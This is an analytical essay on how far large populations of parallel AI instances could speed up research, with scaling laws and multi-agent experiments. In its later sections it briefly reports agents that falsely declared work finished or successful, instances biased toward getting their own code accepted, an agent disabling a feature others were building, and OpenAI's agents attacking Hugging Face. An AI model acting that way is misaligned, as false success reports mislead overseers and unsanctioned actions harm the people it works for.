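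An agent can also complete every part of a task and still fail at the task as a whole. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues took two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers reviewed the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and stronger models have come out since July, but the original researchers were unusually good judges because they had worked on the same questions. An instance like this could save a scientist a lot of programming, but a scientist who relied on its conclusions would have been worse off than without them.

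OpenAI's researchers describe similar problems. Agents still struggle with judgment and with planning experiments, and work that looks finished can need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

In the other sciences, too, models have done much better at answering questions than at carrying out research. According to R&D World's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, leading models beat human chemists on average on a chemistry test and scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 81.2% for human experts. But the best systems scored below 20% at replicating published astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, another test of research work, the best system reached 38.8%, against 83.5% for people with PhDs. These scores probably come from models that are now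 well behind the best, and FrontierMath shows how quickly a score can go out of date. Research may still be harder for models than answering questions, even after these scores are out of date.

### Learning from experience

New employees are often not much use for the first few months, and become valuable as they learn how the organisation works, what the customers dislike and which of their own habits cause trouble. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models lack this ability to learn on the job, which researchers call continual learning. A model can learn things during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the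 instructions became.

Patel returned to the subject when he interviewed Amodei for the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He raised an argument that he loosely attributed to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). AI companies build special training environments to teach models to use spreadsheets and web browsers. A system that learned as people do would not need them, the argument goes, so the companies may be scaling up the wrong thing.

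Amodei agreed that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens when no person ever sees trillions of words, but he guessed that this probably does not matter. A human brain starts with a structure that evolution gave it, while a model starts as random numbers, so he places the first stage of a model's training somewhere between human learning and human evolution. On this view, a new employee's learning should be compared with what the trained model does with the material in its context. Amodei said that models are very good at learning and adapting within a context of a million tokens, and that only the demands of inference prevent longer contexts.

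This is a good answer for many jobs. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Few employees get such a thorough briefing. But it is much less impressive compared with several years in a job, and "only inference" understates the problem, since long contexts sharply reduce what a datacenter can produce. A longer context also doesn't make the learning permanent. An instance can leave useful notes for a million successors to read, but Patel's point was that much of what a skilled worker knows is hard to put into notes.

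The results of 2026 do not settle the dispute. Claude contributed to a six-week project on the Riemann hypothesis, so a model does not need years on the job to do extraordinary work. But Alpöge had been planning for the problem since his student days, and he kept the project on course throughout. METR's time horizons do not settle it either, because they measure how long a task a model can do, not whether it does the tenth such task better than the first. Patel's objection now looks weak for self-contained problems. It still applies to much of ordinary employment, where people are valuable because of what they have learned in a particular workplace, and Amodei's third property, which describes a smart employee, seems to include such work.

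### Finding new questions and methods

In *The Einstein AI Model* (2025), a reply to Amodei's essay, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf objected to its idea of genius. Wolf had always been an excellent student and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He thought this was because he was good at answering questions, while research depends on asking them. In his view, people wrongly imagine Newton or Einstein as a top student scaled up. Copernicus had to propose that the Earth goes round the Sun against nearly everything he had learned, which in machine learning terms was his training data. Wolf thought that AI companies were training very obedient students and testing them with harder and harder exams, such as FrontierMath, and that without a change of direction they would end up with "yes-men on servers".

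Wolf wrote this in March 2025, and part of it now looks wrong. He expected systems that were good at answering known questions to fill gaps in existing knowledge. The Riemann hypothesis was a known question, but generations of mathematicians had failed to answer it with the methods they had. If Alpöge's account is right, a model trained largely to answer questions found a method that the best people in the field had missed. Finding a new method is a large part of what people mean by genius, and in this case it did not require a separate talent for rebellion.

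There is less evidence that an instance can ask new questions. Riemann posed the problem in 1859, and Alpöge chose to attempt it and decided where to look. The closest thing to an exception came in August, when Anthropic set an unreleased version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a long-standing result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of the original request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the result as a major advance that brought the hypothesis no closer to being resolved. Good researchers notice when a failed attempt has produced something else of value, but this by-product was close to the problem that people had set.

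Outside mathematics, the best-known claim of discovery is in dispute. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) questioned how much of the discovery was Claude's. A group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model may still have helped, but the case is weak evidence that it can find something new in biology by itself. The dispute over Navier–Stokes raised the same problem. Models take in so much of other people's work that outsiders can rarely tell where an idea came from. A proof checker doesn't help, because it tests only whether a proof is valid, not whether it is original.

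METR has tested more directly whether models can find worthwhile questions. For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's own researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Linford (2026), in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*, gives a slightly milder account, saying that none met the researchers' standard for inclusion in the report. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is a fair test of Wolf's claim because the designer has to decide what is worth knowing and how to find it out.

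The verdict was milder in an earlier METR experiment, in which six models looked for ways to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers compete. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original, and praised one as clever. These results are perhaps what one would expect from a competent junior researcher.

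Newsroom America's report suggests a reason for the pattern. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and may take years to show. If this is right, the ability to ask good questions should improve more slowly than the ability to answer them, but there is no reason to think it will stay at its current level. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

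Wolf's remaining objection also matters less for some of Amodei's hopes than for others. Medicine already has a long list of open questions, such as what causes Alzheimer's disease, and a population of AI systems that could answer these questions but not think of new ones would still be immensely valuable. But a proposed cause of Alzheimer's does not come with a proof that a computer can check in a day. For such questions, agents' poor reliability and judgment on long research tasks are likely to be a bigger obstacle than any lack of curiosity.

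## What running many instances in parallel adds

A company that has the chips can start more instances, but how much the extra ones add depends on the work. A million instances can do a million unrelated tasks, make a million attempts at the same task, or each take a small part of one large task. The millionth instance would add nearly as much as the first if the tasks were unrelated, but often almost nothing in the other two cases, even if the instances never needed to communicate.

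### Separate tasks

When each instance has its own task, output grows almost in proportion to the number of instances. If one instance can review 20 contracts a day, a million can review 20 million, provided that many are worth reviewing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects this with Gustafson's law, a principle of computing from 1988. Applied to AI, it means using extra agents to solve more routine problems in the same time, instead of finishing a fixed problem sooner.

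Useful tasks run out eventually, and a company will presumably do the most valuable ones first. For ordinary office work, this limit is far off. If the world has about a billion knowledge workers, as Milkweed estimates, a million instances thinking at human speed around the clock would add the equivalent of 3 million workers, or 0.3%.

Tasks that need a genius may run out sooner. Amodei argues that perhaps half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that hundreds more are waiting for scientists who are better at making connections. Some have to come in order because one discovery supplies the tools for the next, which he calls serial dependence. But he thinks many, perhaps most, are independent, so researchers could pursue them all at once. If so, the first few hundred instances could each take a different discovery.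 With a million instances, thousands would work on each one, and they would have to repeat each other's attempts or divide the work.

### Many attempts at one task

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing a success.

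| Chance of success per attempt | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A million instances therefore do much better than a thousand only on a fairly narrow range of problems. On easier problems, at least one of a thousand attempts will almost certainly succeed, and on much harder ones a million attempts will probably all fail.

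All this assumes there is a way to recognise a success, such as a proof checker. If a thousand instances each propose a different cause of Alzheimer's disease and one is right, scientists still have a thousand proposals to test.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests for the fixes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt, so on this kind of problem many attempts by a weaker model beat one attempt by a stronger one.

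The result also falls far short of what the simple formula predicts. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every fault, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Its chance on most of the remaining 44% must have been very low, probably under 1%. Attempts by one model tend to fail on the same problems. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 10 attempts to 100 helped about as much as going from 1 to 10.

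That model is long out of date, and a current one would do much better in a single attempt. But a checker still helps, and developers now run very large efforts where they have one. For example, OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 AI systems on the Navier–Stokes problem, though it is unclear how many of them were making separate attempts at the same step.

### When nobody can check the answer

Without a checker, a company can ask many instances the same question and take the most common answer. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, gives some reason to expect this to work. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

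Copies of one model are unlikely to meet the independence condition. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of yes-or-no questions, but only 10% of the time on the rest, which contain a trap. One instance is right 74% of the time on average. A vote among thousands of instances is right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the traps, so its accuracy can't rise above about 80%. If a checker could recognize correct answers, 44 attempts would give a 99% chance of finding one even on a trap question.

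Statisticians measure this loss as an effective number of independent voters. If each voter is right with probability p, one vote has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of voters has a correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The n voters are then only as good as

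n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.2, ten instances are worth 3.6 independent voters, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for panels of AI judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds a condition, which is that the formula gives an exact ratio of variances only if the voters' errors are equally variable. Copies of one model with the same instructions should satisfy it. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the formula to repeated answers from a model, and reports that the measured correlation predicts how accurate their majority vote will be.

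Measured correlations are higher than 0.2, even between different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Adding more similar models could raise that number to at most about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on about one question in eleven.

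These questions are partly subjective, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not choose. But Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap, and a test in which the models chose the better of two responses gave an effective number of 2.0. Human annotators did better, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of questions. That comparison slightly favors people, because mistakes that most people made were not counted as mistakes.

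In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classifying software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, which implies a correlation of around 0.5. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which on some benchmarks agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Instances that share all their parameters would presumably be at least as alike as models from competing companies.

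The usual reply is that instances need not work in the same way. Their owner can give them different prompts, documents and tools, or, as Amodei suggests, fine-tune groups of them for different jobs. Changing the prompts alone seems to help little. Kohli tried three prompts and two temperature settings, which control how random the output is, and the effective number hardly changed. But those models all judged the same short texts. An instance that runs its own experiment has evidence that the others lack, which should make its errors more independent.

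A million instances voting on a question would be as informative as a thousand independent judges only if the correlation between their judgments were no higher than about 0.001. So voting is a poor use of a large population, and a thousand instances would usually be plenty.

Correlation does not reduce the average output of instances on separate tasks, but it makes their failures happen at the same time. A million human accountants with different blind spots harm some of their clients every year, while a million instances with the same blind spot may harm every client it applies to at once.

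### One task split into parts

A large project gives more instances something different to do, but usually some of its steps cannot begin until others have finished. Amdahl's law, from 1967, gives the resulting limit. Let p now stand for the share of the work that workers can divide among themselves, and suppose that the job takes one worker one unit of time. With n workers, the divisible part takes p/n and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the job is faster by a factor of

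1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

| Share that can be split | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | 1 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 19.6× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 91× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 500× | 999× |

If 95% of a job can be split among workers, no number of them can make it more than 20 times faster, and a thousand already get very close to that. A million workers could make a job 500,000 times faster only if the serial part, the steps that have to follow one another, were no more than about a millionth of the work. In a project that would take one person 100 years of 2,000 working hours, that is 12 minutes. It is hard to think of a scientific project with so little serial work.

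Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, such as the parts of a mathematics library, which the researchers assigned in advance to keep coordination simple. In the most parallel version, 18 of the subtasks were independent, while in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. Extra agents helped most with the parallel version and hardly at all with the serial one, as the law predicts. The typical speedup on the parallel tasks was 2.2-fold, significantly below the law's limit, although teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short of it. The study tested at most five agents, but the limit depends on the structure of the task, so it would also apply to a million.

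Amdahl's law is optimistic because it ignores the overhead of splitting up work. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *SquidAgent* that existing systems that run several agents in parallel are often slower than one agent working alone. One cause is that each worker has to rediscover information that the agent assigning the work already had, such as earlier decisions. Their own system splits a stage of the work only when the time saved exceeds the time lost to this rediscovery and to combining the results. It finished tasks 2.6 times faster on average than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

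Some problems seem to be entirely serial, with each step depending on the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of cellular automata, which are grids of cells whose next states depend on the present states of their neighbours. To find the thousandth state of such a grid, a computer generally has to work out the previous 999. The paper also classes some physical simulations and sequences of decisions as inherently serial. More instances could run more of these simulations at once, but they could not finish a single one sooner by dividing up its steps.

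### Fewer instances that think faster

Faster thinking shortens the serial part too. If each worker is k times faster, every step takes 1/k as long, and the speedup is

k / ((1 − p) + p/n)

For a job that is 95% divisible, the limit rises from 20 to 200 if every instance thinks ten times faster.

Running instances faster means running fewer of them. In Dean's example, the same chips could run 440,000 slow instances or 1,000 that were each 30 times faster. If 95% of a job could be divided among instances, the slow ones together would finish it 20 times faster than one slow instance working alone, and the fast ones would finish it about 590 times faster.

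If none of the job were serial, the slow instances would finish it 15 times sooner. The fast ones finish first once the serial part exceeds roughly one part in 30,000, which is probably true of almost any single project. So it makes sense to run many slow instances to answer customers' questions and a few thousand fast ones to prove a theorem. For Amodei's most ambitious hopes, the speed of the geniuses may well matter more than having millions of them. This applies only where the serial steps consist of thinking, since a faster model does not make cells grow faster.

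### Duplicated research

Even when researchers work on independent questions, some of them will make the same discovery. Economists have a way of allowing for this in models of growth that go back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In a common version, technology at level A improves at the proportional rate

θ × A^(−β) × L^λ

where L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only 1.4 times as fast, and a million researchers count as 1,000. At λ = 0.75, a million count as about 31,600.

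Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the loss when λ is below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect. The duplication can be accidental, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement to inkjet printing. It can also be deliberate, as in a patent race, where several companies pursue the same invention because the first to succeed takes the reward.

Estimates of λ vary enough to support very different views of what a million researchers could do. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many earlier estimates and found an average of around 0.2. It also found some publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour, the relevant measure here.

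The best estimate of λ in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) is 1.33 for the US economy from 1948 to 2014. The standard error is more than 0.8, so the data cannot rule out a value of zero, at which adding researchers makes no difference. The estimate is imprecise because the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose together so steadily that the effects of λ and β were almost impossible to separate. The estimate for the chess program Stockfish is much more precise, at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. But the input there was the number of tests the project ran each day, so the figure measures the return to more testing and only indirectly the return to more programmers.

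Forecasts about AI mostly assume a value for λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes 0.75 from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and calculates that AI researchers could produce more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress in a decade. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 for research on AI software and say they know of no good evidence about the value. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes λ as a possible "parallelization penalty", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes it in the condition for AI research to keep accelerating by itself.

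| λ | Basis | A million researchers count as | Effect of 100 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average in Sequeira and Neves | 16 | 2.5× faster |
| 0.39 | Stockfish tests, Erdil and colleagues | about 220 | 6× faster |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 1,000 | 10× faster |
| 0.6 | Assumption in Davidson and Houlden | about 4,000 | 16× faster |
| 0.75 | Assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | about 31,600 | 32× faster |

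The last column is safer to rely on because economists estimate λ from fields that already have many researchers. Their estimates are better suited to predicting what happens when a field grows than to comparing a million researchers with one. Even a hundredfold increase is far outside what they have observed, since research effort in the US economy grew by about 4% a year over most of the twentieth century.

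There are two reasons to expect λ to be higher for AI instances than for people. First, a company that owns all the instances doesn't need them to compete for a patent and can give each a different question. Second, when a human field expands quickly, the new recruits may be less able than the people already there, which makes the returns to adding people look worse than duplication alone would. Adding copies of a model doesn't have this effect, because every copy is equally able.

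But instances of one model may have the same ideas. Kohli cites Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests, whether the models come from one family or several. A thousand human biologists choosing their own projects would probably pick a wider range than a thousand copies of one biologist. Assigning the questions centrally would help, but the instances might still try the same few methods on them. My guess would be no better than anyone else's, so it seems reasonable to consider the whole range from about 0.4 to 0.8.

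Making copies think faster also helps more here than adding copies. Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times faster, which gives 900 times as much thinking. If it all came from extra copies at human speed, λ = 0.6 would reduce the gain to 59-fold. With 30 copies at 30 times the speed, duplication reduces only the gain from the extra copies, and the total gain is about 230-fold, as long as the research does not have to wait for anything except thinking.

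Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold. In the growth model, at λ = 0.5, a tenfold speedup requires a hundred times as many researchers of the present standard. For a field of 10,000 researchers, a million instances could meet that requirement, while a hundredfold speedup would require 100 million. Amodei is also very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, but for different reasons: some steps must follow others, and experiments take time.

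## How instances would work together

Amodei's sixth property is that instances can work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". People collaborate well in groups of ten, but in groups of ten thousand they need managers, meetings and reports, which take time and lose information. So the comparison does not show how much a million instances could do together, or whether they would have to organise themselves as people do.

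### Why large groups lose efficiency

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. That is 45 pairs for ten people, about 500,000 for a thousand and about 500 billion for a million. Ten people can all keep in touch, but in a group of a million, someone who spent one minute with each of the others would need more than eight working years to meet everyone.

Software engineers know this problem from *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The people who already understand the project have to spend time training the newcomers, and each newcomer adds more communication links.

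The usual way to limit the number of communication links is a hierarchy. If each manager has ten reports, a million workers need six layers of managers, or 111,111 managers. Everyone except the top manager has one link upward, so the organisation needs about 1.1 million links instead of the 500 billion needed to connect every pair of workers.

But managers pass on summaries, which leave things out. If each hand-off keeps 95% of what the person at the top intended, about 74% (0.95^6) reaches the workers six layers down. A message between two workers in different branches may have to go up six layers and down six more, which leaves about 54%. This estimate is pessimistic because people ask questions and correct misunderstandings, but that takes time.

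An organisation can reduce the number of hand-offs by giving each manager more reports:

| Reports per manager | Layers of managers for a million workers | Intent that survives at 95% per hand-off | At 99% per hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 74% | 94% |
| 100 | 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 90% | 98% |

Few people could closely supervise 100 others, let alone 1,000. An AI manager might do better because it reads much faster. But if it has a context window of a million tokens and supervises 1,000 instances, their summaries can average at most 1,000 tokens each, or about 750 words. With fewer layers of management, each manager supervises more instances, so each summary has to be shorter and probably leaves out more.

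### What copies can do that colleagues cannot

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that AI workers would avoid most of these costs. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a hypothetical company in which every worker and manager is an AI. He was only "25% sure" that such firms would work roughly this way, but several of the advantages he lists follow directly from the fact that software can be copied.

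First, a company can copy a trained worker. Brooks's new programmers needed training, but an instance copied with its context starts with everything the original had read. The company could also copy a whole team that had worked well together. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive, which would all pursue the same strategy and could review every change to the company's code.

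However, copies are identical only at the moment of copying. After that, each one sees different things, and the copy at the bottom of the hierarchy does not know what the copy at the top has since learned. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which agents' understanding of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Giving every copy everything the original knew would also be impractical, because long contexts cut a datacenter's output so sharply.

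Instances can also share full records of their work, which another instance can read in minutes, whereas a person tells a colleague only a small part of what happened. This is an advantage in a small team, but context length soon limits it. An instance that writes 33 tokens a second produces about 119,000 an hour, so a context of a million tokens has room for an hour's work by about eight colleagues and nothing else. In a population of a million, each instance could read the full records of only a handful of others and would have to rely on summaries of the rest, as people do.

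Patel goes further and expects a central AI to absorb what all the copies have learned. They might send it summaries, exchange the model's internal representations directly, or have their lessons written into its parameters. He says the result would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". This would be an enormous advantage, but it is the most speculative one. In the large projects that companies have described, agents pass each other text and files. Writing lessons into the parameters would require something like the on-the-job learning that Patel says current models lack. He acknowledges in a footnote that it might be better for the copies to keep communicating in tokens, because having to compress what they know is a useful discipline.

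The last advantage is that an instance has no career to protect. Human employees may hide bad news, defend their department's budget or avoid a risky project that would be good for the company. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and Patel thinks it would disappear inside an AI firm.

The evidence so far is more mixed. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using dozens of Claude instances to translate a large program. He writes that a Claude that has written some code is biased toward getting it accepted, just as a human programmer is, so he had other instances review it. This bias evidently doesn't depend on career incentives. Instances may also share an aim that differs from their owner's, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Patel expects the principal-agent problem to get worse in one place, between the AI managers, who would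 know everything about the firm, and its human shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

Copying and merging would also spread mistakes. If the original misunderstood its instructions, every copy would too, and a false lesson written into the shared parameters would reach the whole firm at once. In a human company, some employees might not hear the false lesson, or might not believe it.

### Experiments with small teams

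Most experiments have tested a few agents on tasks that take minutes or hours. One of the best-known favourable results comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). In the system it describes, a lead agent plans how to answer a user's question and starts several subagents, typically three to five, which search for different things at the same time. Each subagent has its own context and sends back only the findings it selects as important. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher on Anthropic's internal tests than Opus 4 working alone.

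The team did especially well on questions with many separate parts. When asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, it divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

This team also used far more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of web searching, token use accounted for 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens, although a single agent with a limited context could not easily have used the extra tokens as effectively.

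Work can go wrong when one agent hands it to another, as it did in early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system. Some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple question. When one lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic had to teach the lead agent to brief each subagent much as good human managers brief their staff, with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on sources and clear limits to the task.

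Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving teams and single agents the same total budget of reasoning steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and type of team. The teams took four forms:

- In independent teams, agents worked separately and another agent joined their answers together without checking them.
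- In centralized teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it.
- In decentralized teams, the agents discussed the task with one another.
- Hybrid teams had a lead agent and some discussion.

The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | One agent's score | Best type of team, compared with one agent | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
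| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than one agent. The financial tasks suited them because one agent could study a company's official filings while others read the news and examined its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move the materials and make it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the materials, which every agent could already see, and this left less of its budget for making the wall.

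Teams rarely helped when one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less to gain and the overhead of coordination stayed the same. A more able instance needs less help with any given task, so teamwork might add less in a country of geniuses. But people would presumably also give geniuses harder tasks, on which a single instance might still fail most of the time.

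Kim and colleagues also estimated how far mistakes spread, using the agents' logs to gauge how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. But the teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, and the error measure did not help to predict performance once the analysis allowed for other differences between teams. Still, having somebody check the work made a difference. To classify the failures, they used Cemri and colleagues' list of 14 ways that teams of agents go wrong. These involve unclear specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results, which are also problems in human teams.

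The study's main limits are that no team had more than four agents and that its models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best. Newer models may delegate better, but they still cannot start a step that depends on an earlier one until the earlier one is done.

In a November 2026 experiment with larger teams, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between one and 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. The number of tokens per agent fell until the team reached around eight agents, then rose. The total rose throughout.

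A simple model produces this pattern. Suppose a project needs F tokens of work however many agents there are, each agent uses w tokens for itself, and each pair of agents uses c tokens to stay in touch. The average per agent is then

F/n + w + c(n − 1)/2

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the last one grows, and the average is lowest at n = √(2F/c). F has to be 32 times c for the minimum to fall at eight agents, and 500 billion times c for it to fall at a million. The formula shows why a million agents could not all talk to one another, however large the project, though Wu and colleagues do not assume it.

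The experiment is weaker evidence about how large a team should be. Tokens per agent can fall because each agent does less, and the measure doesn't show whether the application works. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025), which borrows from economists' studies of how firms grow, suggests a better test, which is to compare two teams that differ by one agent and see whether the extra agent was worth adding. Wu and colleagues also designed a more structured team, in which a coordinator assigned the work and limited the agents' conversations. It produced competitive results with about as many tokens as existing systems, but took longer.

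### Larger projects

Three software projects in 2026 were much larger than these teams or ran much longer. They were demonstrations without a control group, run by people who wanted them to work, but they lasted days or weeks and their organisers reported many of the failures.

The largest was a web browser built by agents at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor engineer Wilson Lin describes trying several ways of organising the agents before finding one that worked. A single agent lost track of the project and kept announcing that it had succeeded. Lin then tried a team of equals that used a shared file to record what each agent was working on. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't change it at once. The agents held their locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the pace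 of one to three. They also chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts. People might behave this way to protect their careers, but the agents seem to have done so because the team lacked structure.

Next he tried a hierarchy, with a planner, an executor in charge of the workers, and a judge that decided when the job was done. That solved many of the problems, but everyone had to wait for the slowest worker. When he gave the executor the planner's job as well, it became overloaded. It stopped working at random, did tasks itself instead of delegating them, and declared the work finished too early. Patel had suggested that only the number of chips would limit how much an AI manager could oversee. At least with the models of late 2025, a single manager reached its limit much sooner.

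In the final version, a main planner divided the project into parts and gave the larger ones to subplanners, which could divide them again. Each worker did one task on its own copy of the code, then sent a report to the planner that had set the task. Workers did not communicate with each other and had no information about the wider project. Lin also removed an agent that checked and combined everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for its approval.

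*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview by the software developer Simon Willison, reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine, during a week in which nobody intervened. The agents mostly stayed out of each other's way because the planners had divided the tasks well. Cursor's announcement, quoted in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), mentions over a million lines of code and trillions of tokens.

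The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, but rather slowly. It could not run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because an agent had switched it off while others were still working on it. Lin never meant the browser to be a finished product. He says the system's token output grew in proportion to the number of agents. This shows that the agents kept busy, but it does not measure how much each one added to the browser.

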